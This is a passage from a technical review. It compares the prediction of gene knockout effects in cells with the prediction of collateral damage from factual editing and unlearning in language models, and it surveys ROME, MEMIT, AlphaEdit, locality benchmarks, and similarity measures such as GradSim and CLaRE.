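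A mild mutation can therefore seem to have narrow effects even though deleting the same gene would have wide ones. Trial ablations of a language model could mislead in the same way if a developer weakened a component slightly and assumed that removing it would do more damage of the same kind. The simulations probably overestimate the number of jumps, because they don't allow rerouting and they count drops in production as small as 0.01%, which no laboratory test would detect.

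There is also no general curve for extrapolating from partial to full loss of a gene. Bauer, Li and Siegal (2015), in *Essential gene disruptions reveal complex relationships between phenotypic robustness, pleiotropy, and fitness*, studied 873 yeast strains, each with one essential gene weakened so that the cell typically makes between a tenth and half of the normal amount of that gene's protein. They found that the relationship between a gene's activity and the cell's fitness was different for each gene.

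By a conservative estimate, weakening 175 of the 873 genes (20%) also made genetically identical cells vary more in shape. Only about 7% of nonessential genes have this effect when deleted. In these cases, even a perfect prediction of the average effect would miss much of what happens to a single cell.

### Predicting gene activity with deep learning

A large enough model might learn all these dependencies from data. Several groups have built foundation models of the cell, which are neural networks trained on gene activity in millions of single cells. They learn much as language models do, usually by filling in values hidden during training. Some developers reported that their models could predict how gene activity changes after a perturbation (any deliberate change to a gene's activity).

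Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models, GEARS and CPA. Three of the foundation models were not designed to predict the effects of gene perturbations, so the researchers added a linear step to turn those models' output into predictions.

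The first test used an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other half. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared them with two baselines. The "no change" baseline predicts that the cell will look like an unaltered one. The additive baseline adds up the two single effects. For each measured gene, on a logarithmic scale, it predicts

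activity with A and B = activity with A alone + activity with B alone − activity with neither.

If a gene's activity is 5 in unaltered cells, 6 with alteration A and 7 with alteration B, adding the two changes gives a prediction of 8 for the pair. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula, which uses no data from any pair.

The additive baseline does well partly because most effects do add up. Only 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene clearly departed from the sum. A more complex model should be most useful for predicting these departures, since the additive baseline can't predict any of them. But no model identified them better than the "no change" baseline, which finds some by accident because, when two single effects are large, predicting no change amounts to predicting that the pair does less than the sum. The models rarely predicted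 that a pair would do more than the sum, and were even more rarely right when they did. Synthetic lethality is an extreme case of a pair doing more than the sum.

The second test was closer to a knockout. It used experiments that had reduced the activity of single genes, and the models had to predict the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. One baseline always predicted the average result of the training perturbations. Another was a linear model that describes each perturbed gene and each measured gene with ten numbers and fits weights to connect them. None of the deep learning models in this test consistently beat either baseline.

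A linear model that used results from a separate perturbation experiment beat every other approach in two of the three tests on a different kind of cell. Its predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two kinds of cell. This fits the yeast results, because past knockouts are more informative when the two backgrounds are more alike.

### Why the average is hard to beat

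Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) independently found the same thing in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*. They scored each method by the correlation between predicted and actual changes across all genes. The average scored 0.07 higher than GEARS and 0.10 higher than scGPT, one of the foundation models. On the 20 most affected genes, scGPT did better than the average on two of the three datasets, but the overall difference was not significant. The average does well because cells with different genes perturbed tend to resemble each other.

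In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) studied how closely the effects of different perturbations resemble each other in ten datasets. Many perturbations cause the same general reactions, such as stress or a halt in cell division. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of unaltered cells. A model can score well by predicting this common reaction and nothing specific to the gene. Across the datasets, the correlation between the strength of the common reaction and the model's score was 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS.

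Viñas Torné and colleagues then measured changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from an unaltered one, which removes most of the reaction that perturbations have in common. Every method scored poorly on single genes whose perturbation was not in the training data, though scGPT was slightly ahead. scGPT had still learned something about specific genes, because it partly distinguished perturbations that make chromosomes unstable from those that don't, with an AUC of 0.73. No other method did much better than chance.

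However small its error, the average can't rank perturbations, since it makes the same prediction for all of them.

### The dispute in 2026

In the main reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is mostly in how predictions are scored. A good measure should clearly separate a prediction that contains no information from one that is about as good as the data allow. They checked 13 measures on 14 datasets and found that two of the most common often fail this test: mean squared error, and the correlation between predicted and measured changes from unaltered cells. On measures that pass, such as those that give more weight to genes that respond, deep learning models beat the average and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one.

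*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, partly reconciles the two sides. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases and failed on about 30%. Deep learning models did better on that 30%, predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly. The difficult cases were perturbations with unusual effects, and whether a gene was difficult to predict depended on the cell type. If this is right, overall averages hide the models' real gains, but the size of an unusual effect remains unpredictable.

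Changing the measure can reverse which perturbations look easy to predict. Li, You and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*. When they scored predictions of each gene's final activity, weak perturbations looked easiest because the cells hardly changed, but strong perturbations looked easiest when they scored predictions of the change itself. No method worked consistently on cell types for which it had no perturbation data in training.

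In October 2026, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, found problems with both sides' claims. They compared eight methods on six datasets in which researchers had reduced the activity of single genes. These are some of the results, averaged over the datasets:

| Method | Correlation with the actual changes | Share of the most affected genes identified |
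|---|---|---|
| Random forest using known gene functions | 0.55 | 7.2% |
| Random forest using a foundation model's description of genes | 0.52 | 7.1% |
| Average of the training data | 0.49 | 6.7% |
| Linear model | 0.48 | 6.1% |
| GEARS | 0.45 | 6.3% |

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, is much simpler than GEARS. The best method used a public catalog of what each gene does, which is available before any perturbation. It beat the average but still identified only about 7% of the genes that changed most.

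Panagopoulos and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of scoring predictions. Many methods make one prediction per perturbation, and the scoring software copies that prediction once for each observed cell. The copies make tiny predicted changes look statistically significant. Even a baseline that predicts the average unaltered cell appeared to predict significant changes in 69% of the cases tested.

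Ahlmann-Eltze, who was first author on the 2025 comparison, no longer treats the matter as settled. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review by Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues published in April 2026, says that "the jury is still out". The evidence indicates that deep learning models have learned a modest amount about the effects of specific genes, but that simple methods predict those effects nearly as well.

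Predicting whether a knockout will affect one chosen trait may be easier than predicting all of its effects. *A graph-based learning approach to predict the effects of gene perturbations* (Jin, Sverchkov and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict whether disabling a gene will affect a given trait, such as how much cholesterol a cell takes up. The models used known protein interactions and each protein's function and location in the cell. They were fairly accurate on all four traits tested, and did better than baselines that used only how close the gene is to the trait in the interaction network. A model trained on one trait was often useful for another.

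## Editing locality: how far a small change to a model spreads

A factual edit overwrites one fact in a language model, for example so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. A formula gives at least the first step in how the effects of such an edit spread through the model, whereas geneticists have no formula for how the effects of losing a gene spread through a cell. A developer could use the same editing methods to overwrite a fact that the model shouldn't know. Because the target is a single fact, almost any other change counts as collateral damage.

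### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix in one MLP layer. When the model reads the last token of a subject's name, the first of the layer's two matrices and a nonlinear step produce a vector k, which identifies the subject. The second matrix, W, turns k into v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat the layer as a key-value store, with k as the key and v as the value. The value carries facts about the subject, which later layers can use to answer a question.

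To make an edit, a developer first picks a layer, which Meng and colleagues did with causal tracing, a test of which activations matter for recalling a fact. The subject's key, k₁, is the average of k over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. An optimizer then searches for a value v₁ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes a phrase like "Space Needle is a". The last step changes W so that it turns k₁ into v₁ while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible:

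new W = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ ÷ (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The matrix C describes how keys usually vary, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.

The formula also gives the effect on every other subject. If another subject's key is k, its value moves by

(v₁ − Wk₁) × (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

The first part is the full change that the edited subject receives. The rest is a number measuring how much the two keys overlap. It equals 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a subject whose key doesn't overlap with k₁. If it is 0.3 for Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, the market's value moves by 30% of the full change, which may be enough to make the model place the market in Paris too. A developer can calculate this geometric predictor before making the edit. However, it describes only one layer's output, and whether the answer changes depends on what later layers do with the shifted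 value.

ROME stores one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stores thousands at once. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys, and let the columns of R be the differences between the values those keys should have and the values they have now. The change to W is then

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where C₀ represents the keys already in use, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect them. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods have the same objective and differ in strictness. ROME must store the new fact exactly, while MEMIT accepts small errors in the new facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters).

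The choice of editing method makes a large difference when many facts are added. When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to add 10,000 facts to GPT-J, the model got 96.7% of the new answers right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts only fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they instead applied ROME once for each fact, the model got 21.0% of the new answers right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

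### What locality tests miss

Researchers usually test locality by asking the model about facts that the edit should leave alone, and the result depends heavily on which facts they include. zsRE, an older set of questions, pairs each edit with one unrelated fact picked at random. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, got 24.2% of these right before editing and 23.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, so fine-tuning looks harmless on this test.

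Meng and colleagues suspected that damage would mostly affect similar subjects, so they built CounterFact, which includes prompts about subjects similar to the edited one. If the edit says that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, for example, the test includes prompts about other physicists, such as Robert Millikan. The model passes a prompt if it still gives the true answer (physics) a higher probability than the new one (medicine). Fine-tuning reduced GPT-2 XL's score on these prompts from 78.1% to 40.4%, while ROME reduced it only to 75.4%.

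The neighborhood test can still miss much of the damage from an edit, because it compares the probabilities of only two answers. After one of the fine-tuning methods, GPT-2 XL described Millikan's field as "the study of the physical and biological aspects of the human mind". Despite this error, the model would still pass the test on Millikan if "physics" remained more probable than "medicine". The test also does not check other facts about Pierre Curie, such as whom he married.

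In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested an edit's ripple effect, which they define as all the other facts that must change to keep the model's knowledge consistent. If Lionel Messi moves to a new team, for example, he may also play in a different league and live in a different country. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has four criteria for facts that should change and two for facts that shouldn't. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the brother should also gain Prince as a sibling, but Prince's mother should stay the same. The term "ripple effect" now also covers unwanted changes, as *ChainEdit* (2025) describes, and researchers have proposed similarity measures such as GradSim and CLaRE to predict which facts will change.

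Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 37.6% of the questions about other facts about the same subject that should not have changed. Stricter scoring explains some of the contrast with the neighborhood test, because here the model has to write out the right answer. Even so, an edit can spare similar subjects and seriously damage what the model knows about the edited subject. GPT-2 XL did even worse on simple logical consequences of the edit, with 26.5% correct.

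Some edits should change far more facts than others. If Rome were in France, the Colosseum would be too, and people in Rome would probably speak French. Cohen and colleagues call the number of facts that should change the severity of the edit, and expect it to be higher for popular subjects. Consistent with this, after edits to GPT-J with the ROME method, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Popularity is easy to look up before an edit, but it doesn't predict damage in general. For questions with several correct answers, such as a person's siblings, models kept the old answers more often when the subject was popular.

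RippleEdits is also limited because it checks only facts within two steps of the edit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if editing the capital of France changed the model's answer about the population of Poland, their benchmark wouldn't reveal it.

### The size of the change

Damage to unrelated capabilities seems to depend on how much the weights change overall. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models and tested them on eight unrelated tasks, including math problems and summarization. Performance generally fell as edits accumulated. With one method, KN, a single edit to less than 1% of the weights reduced performance on every task almost to zero, so the share of weights an edit changes is a poor predictor of the damage.

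They then measured how far ROME moves the weights of the matrix it edits in GPT-2 XL:

| Edits | Sum of absolute changes | Weights that changed by more than 7.7% | Weights that changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,248 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to this growth. The trend alone is weak evidence, because anything that grows with the number of edits would correlate with the damage. Better evidence comes from their remedy, RECT, which keeps the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and cancels the rest. With RECT, the edited models kept over 94% of their editing performance and did better on most of the unrelated tasks, though not on sentiment analysis.

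PRUNE, a method from Ma and colleagues, limits the edited matrix's condition number, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector divided by the least it can stretch one. When this ratio is high, a small relative error in the input can become a large one in the output. Repeated edits raise the ratio, so PRUNE shrinks the largest stretches that the edits add.

Neither remedy has worked well over many edits. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often the model ranked the new answer above the old one for edited subjects, and the old answer above the new one for their neighbors. The next part explains AlphaEdit, a newer method.

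| Method | New answer, edited subjects | Old answer, neighbors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 33.8% | 68.2% | 102.0 |
| MEMIT | 48.0% | 52.5% | 100.5 |
| RECT | 33.9% | 70.1% | 104.0 |
| PRUNE | 35.5% | 67.9% | 103.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 73.3% | 173.0 |

Most of the edits made by ROME, RECT and PRUNE failed, so their respectable neighbor scores are weak evidence that the edits stayed local. If a model prefers the new answer equally often for edited subjects and for their neighbors, the edit success and neighbor scores add up to 100. The first four methods come close to that, so their edits barely distinguish the intended subjects from similar ones. MEMIT's scores are about what random preferences would give. Yang and colleagues were promoting their own method and may not have found the best settings for the others. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, PRUNE's scores match ROME's to two decimal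 places, which suggests that PRUNE's constraint had no effect.

The decline can be gradual or sudden. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J, one at a time, and found that neighborhood scores fell steadily with both ROME and MEMIT. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) made one ROME edit to each of many copies of GPT-J. Some copies then had extremely high perplexity, and one that the researchers tested could only write nonsense. They proposed using perplexity to detect collapse without running a whole set of benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues later traced ROME's single-edit collapses to an inconsistency in its code, so those collapses are weak evidence about editing in general. Perplexity is still a useful warning sign, but a developer can measure it only after making the edit.

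Adding up changes in the weights also treats every weight as equally important. An alternative is to measure how much the model's predictions change, using KL divergence. It is 0 if two models give every next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that when a model learns a new task, its KL divergence from the original model on that task tracks how much it forgets better than the change in its weights does. Measuring this divergence also requires the changed model, so it is more useful for explaining forgetting than for predicting it.

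Yang and colleagues use an approximation that connects the two measures. For a small change,

KL divergence ≈ ½ × the sum of FΔ² over all the changed weights,

where Δ is the change in a weight and F is its Fisher information, the average squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Changing a weight by 0.01 therefore costs 100 times as much if F is 100 as it does if F is 1. The approximation ignores interactions between weights, but F comes from the intact model. For methods such as ROME, a formula gives Δ before anyone alters the model, so a developer can calculate the expected cost in advance. Unlearning by further training has no such formula.

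Yang and colleagues' FisherEdit penalizes changes to the weights according to F. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 75.7% of neighbors kept the old answer with this penalty, compared with 72.2% with a penalty that treated all changes equally. In both cases, 99.9% of the edits took effect. It therefore matters which weights change, but keeping the change small accounts for most of the benefit. These experiments show that limiting a change reduces the damage, but predicting how much damage a new edit will do is harder.

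### AlphaEdit and the null space

*AlphaEdit* (2024) aims to make damage to chosen facts impossible. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of the facts to preserve. The layer's values for them are WK₀ before the edit and (W + Δ)K₀ after it, so nothing changes if ΔK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit multiplies the change by a projection matrix P that erases every direction the preserved keys use, which means that PK₀ = 0. Then

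(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀,

however large Δ is. The directions that P leaves alone form the null space.

Suppose keys have only two coordinates and every preserved key has the form (a, 0). P then erases the first coordinate, so an edit to the key (3, 4) can use only the 4. The preserved keys have a zero in that position, so the edit doesn't affect them. But P would reduce the key (3, 0) to (0, 0), so a developer couldn't edit a fact with that key.

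Real keys probably use nearly every direction at least a little, which would leave no room for edits. AlphaEdit therefore relaxes the rule. The eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ measure how heavily the preserved keys use each direction, and P erases only the directions whose eigenvalue exceeds a threshold τ. Preserved values can now change, but the sum of their squared changes is at most

τ × the sum of the squared entries of ΔP.

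This means the size of the change matters after all. The guarantee also covers only the keys in K₀. As *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out, these come from a finite sample of text, so the protection is only approximate for everything else.

The projection may not be what makes AlphaEdit work. Yang and colleagues found that only a few dozen directions exceed the default threshold τ in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so P erases almost nothing. AlphaEdit also penalizes large changes. Scores barely changed when they turned off the projection but kept this penalty, and performance collapsed when they weakened the penalty instead. Lowering τ made P erase more directions and protected neighbors better, but fewer edits took effect, presumably because the erased directions also carried information the edits needed.

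In a replication, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed the main editing scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000:

| Model | Edits | New answer, edited subjects | Old answer, neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% |
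| GPT-J | 0 | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-J | 2,000 | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 97.8% | 62.2% |

After 2,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's neighbor score had already fallen by about 20 points. After 5,000, the preferences of both Llama-3-8B and GPT-J were close to chance. GPT-J's recovery by 10,000 edits is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan don't rule out an error in the evaluation.

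Llama-3-8B's general abilities declined too. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000. The original tests of AlphaEdit stopped at 3,000 edits, before most of this damage appeared.

The results also depend on the model's architecture. On Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8% of AlphaEdit's edits took effect and the neighbor score fell by only four points, but on Gemma-2-2B only 45.3% took effect. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma's rescaling of each MLP layer's output is responsible, because the change that reaches the residual stream then differs from the one AlphaEdit computes.

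The choice of locality test also matters. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues measured a specificity (the score for facts that should stay the same) of 72.8% on CounterFact and 33.4% on RippleEdits.

### Damage that standard scores miss

Suresh and Hariharan noticed that the edited models often wrote incoherent text, even when their editing and neighborhood scores matched the original results. A flaw in the text-generation code seemed to cause part of the problem. Working around it helped the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherently. A score that compares the probabilities of two answers doesn't measure whether the generated text is coherent.

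Benchmarks can also miss damage from unlearning. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), Ko and colleagues generated new test questions, some closely related to the deleted material and some less so, and found that unlearned models had lost harmless knowledge without a matching drop on standard benchmarks. Because their method searches for failures, it is better at showing that such losses exist than at estimating how common they are.

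Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed an audit that doesn't require anyone to guess what has changed. The original and changed models answer the same prompts. A language model reads some of the paired answers and describes a difference between them. A second language model then uses the description to judge which model wrote answers that the first one hadn't read. The difference counts only if these judgments are more accurate than chance, after a correction for testing many descriptions.

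Pope and colleagues audited Llama-3-8B after ten ROME edits. A standard persona test, which measures how likely a model is to say "yes" or "no" to statements about values and personality, showed almost no change. But when the original and edited models wrote long answers to prompts based on those statements, the audit confirmed an average of 41 of 135 proposed differences between them. On BOLD, a set of prompts about people and groups for the model to continue, it confirmed about 37 of 50. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception.

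One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so part of the drift seems to have spread from the edits themselves. We would expect this from ROME's formula, which pushes every overlapping key toward the new answer. The ethical shift is harder to explain. The differences were subtle, with average AUCs of 0.63 on the persona prompts and 0.71 on BOLD. Each description combines several traits, and the audit confirms only that the description as a whole helps to tell the models apart, so some of the individual traits may be wrong. Other sets of edits might have different effects.

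The same audit found much less change in a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. It confirmed no differences on the persona prompts and about ten of 50 on BOLD, where the unlearned model gave vaguer and less accurate answers. Ten small edits therefore had more noticeable side effects than unlearning the entire series. This suggests that an edit with a narrow target can still have broad effects, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models.

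This kind of audit can only find damage that has already happened. MNEME has the same limit, although *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as predicting side effects. It compares the activations of the original and changed models to find which concepts have become weaker or stronger. After three models unlearned hazardous biology, MNEME flagged 88–96% of the MMLU subjects on which they had become worse. This measure ignores false alarms, so flagging every subject would score 100%.

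As one baseline that needed no access to the changed model, Kassem and colleagues asked GPT-4o which subjects seemed related to the material being unlearned. It identified only 41–47% of the subjects the model got worse at, no more than random guessing did, although it may have flagged fewer subjects than random guessing did.

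## Similarity between what is removed and what is kept

Before changing the model, a developer can measure how similar the target is to something the model should keep by comparing the gradients the two produce, the model's activations on them, or the texts themselves. These measures are more precise than asking GPT-4o how related the two are. If collateral damage falls mainly on whatever is similar to the target, a high score suggests that removing the target will damage the item meant to be kept.

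### Why aligned gradients spread damage

The gradient of the loss on a text is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Let f be an item to forget and k an item to keep, with gradients g_f and g_k. If a developer changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the loss on k changes by about

g_k · Δ,

which is each slope times the change in its weight, added up. Gradient ascent on f takes the step Δ = ηg_f, where η is a small positive number. The loss on f therefore rises by about η(g_f · g_f), and the loss on k by about η(g_k · g_f). Dividing the second increase by the first gives the ratio of damage to forgetting:

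ρ ≈ (g_k · g_f) ÷ (g_f · g_f) = cosine of the angle between the gradients × (length of g_k ÷ length of g_f).

Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradients g_f = (3, 4) and g_k = (5, 0). The dot product of g_f with itself is 25 and with g_k is 15, so ρ is about 0.6. A step that raises the loss on f by 0.25 raises the loss on k by about 0.15. If g_k were (4, −3), the gradients would be perpendicular and the loss on k would barely change. If the gradients pointed in opposite directions, forgetting f would improve k.

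GradSim, which Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, is the cosine in this formula. They define it using gradients of the answers' probabilities instead of the losses, but each probability gradient points exactly opposite to the corresponding loss gradient, so the cosine is the same. GradSim leaves out the gradients' lengths, so it can't give the size of the leak even when the formula holds.

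The formula holds only for small changes, and unlearning often makes large ones. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive a similar result and recalculate the dot product at every step of unlearning. They used about 60 steps of gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget facts about invented authors. In the first 20 steps, the effect on the forget set could exceed the damage to other data. Then both grew enormously. The gradient of a token's log probability contains the factor 1/p, where p is the token's probability, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already forgotten. By about step 30 this factor had passed 10¹⁷. A gradient from the intact model doesn't reveal this growth, and recalculating it at each step requires carrying out the unlearning, so it can't predict the damage beforehand.

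The formula also says little about items that the model has learned well. Their gradients are close to zero on average, so the first-order change mostly cancels out and the damage comes from curvature. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* works this out for linear regression. After gradient ascent on a data point with features x_f, the expected extra loss on a kept point with features x_k, compared with retraining, is roughly proportional to

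(x_k · x_f)².

The weights move along x_f, which shifts the prediction for the kept point in proportion to the overlap. The squared error grows with the square of that shift, so halving the overlap cuts the damage to a quarter. The paper's experiments are on image classifiers, where the classes most similar to a deleted digit lost the most accuracy.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* also analyzes a method that trains on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. In the idealized case, this fully restores performance on the retain set, but performance on new examples that overlap with the forget set remains damaged. A developer who tests only on the retain set used in training could therefore miss the damage.

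Both calculations assume a forgetting method that does nothing to protect the kept item. A method could instead move the weights in a direction perpendicular to g_k that still raises the loss on f, unless the two gradients are parallel. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition under which no small step can achieve the required forgetting without harming the retain set. A developer can check this condition before unlearning starts, but it covers only one step, and demanding more forgetting per step makes harm harder to avoid. Similar gradients therefore make collateral damage likely, but the amount depends on the method.

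### Testing GradSim

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on RippleEdits, using ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. They looked mainly at facts that should change along with the edited one. For example, an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria should also change his language to Arabic. The more similar the gradients of the two facts were, the more probable the correct new answer became, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.85. However, the data points formed two clusters, probably successful and failed edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one.

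Collateral damage concerns the facts that should stay the same. For these, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between a fact's similarity to the edited fact and the change in its answer's probability. This may be because they counted increases as positive and decreases as negative, so the changes cancel out if an edit makes some similar facts more probable and others less.

GradSim did help to explain some strange failures, because similarity between gradients can differ from similarity in meaning. After the DiCaprio edit, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The edited statement and its negation have opposite meanings but very similar gradients. In a model trained on Chinese and English, the same fact in the two languages usually had a GradSim near zero, and edits made in one language carried over poorly to the other.

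### CLaRE

CLaRE (Critical Layer Representation Entanglement) compares activations instead of gradients. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, give the model a prompt for each fact, such as "The official language of Germany is", and record the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name. They do this at a single layer, the last of those that causal tracing identifies as important for recalling facts. It is usually about a third of the way through the model. If h₁ and h₂ are the vectors for two facts, then

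CLaRE = (h₁ · h₂) ÷ (length of h₁ × length of h₂).

CLaRE measures the similarity between two facts as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. On Llama-3-8B, it takes a third as long to calculate as GradSim and stores about 16 kilobytes per fact instead of 32 gigabytes, so a developer can compare thousands of facts with each other.

To test CLaRE, Baser and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models. They edited one fact in each pair, using five editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit), and measured how much the other fact changed. One measure was the change in the log probability of its original answer, in either direction. The other was the distance between the model's logits before and after the edit. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. The table shows the range of Spearman correlations across the five methods:

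| Model | Change measured | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Log probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | Logits | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | Logits | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | Log probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | Logits | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE beat GradSim in all 30 comparisons, but its correlations would probably be lower on facts picked at random. Baser and colleagues chose pairs of facts that cover a wide range of effects under AlphaEdit. Most pairs in their full collection of 11,427 facts score between 0.2 and 0.6 on CLaRE, a range where edits change little, so a random sample would contain mostly small effects, which are hard to rank.

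The outcomes are also changes, not necessarily losses of ability. An edit that makes a right answer more probable counts the same as one that makes it less probable. The logits can also change without affecting the model's behavior, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The test shows that CLaRE can find facts that an edit will disturb, but not that the model will get those facts wrong.

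The paper's comparison of different layers also conflicts with the table. For Llama-3-8B's logits at the layer CLaRE uses, it gives correlations of 0.62–0.71, while the table gives 0.80–0.88, although the comparison is described as using the same pairs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Even the lower figures are well above GradSim's.

Baser and colleagues found that edits had little effect on facts with a CLaRE score below about 0.7, and that effects grew sharply above that score. High scores were less reliable predictors than low ones. When they changed the capital of Denmark to London in GPT-2 XL, the log probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden moved by only 0.07, despite a score of 0.88. Some of the other effects they call "minimal" are not that small. Changing the official language of Germany in Llama-3-8B moved the log probability of Poland's official language by 1.43,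 a fourfold change in probability.

The threshold may also mean different things in different models. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen has a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. In Llama-3-8B, no fact passes that threshold with more than 89 others. These are counts of similar vectors, and nobody edited the facts to test whether all the similar ones would change too.

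CLaRE may do so well partly because it comes close to directly measuring how much two subjects' keys overlap. With all five editing methods, an edit's effect on another subject depends on this overlap, and the model computes the keys from the residual stream at nearly the same place where CLaRE measures the stream. GradSim instead compares gradients over all the weights, most of which the edit never changes. If this explanation is right, CLaRE's advantage may not carry over to unlearning by further training, which changes weights throughout the model.

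CLaRE also can't distinguish between facts whose prompts are identical up to the end of the subject. It uses the vector at the subject's last token, and a language model processes text from left to right, so that vector can't depend on the words that follow. The prompts "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" and "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" therefore give the same vector and a score of 1, although an edit may affect the two facts differently. Baser and colleagues also didn't compare CLaRE with a simple measure of how similar the prompts' wording is. Many of their facts share a sentence pattern, so such a baseline might have done fairly well.

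### Predicting damage from unlearning

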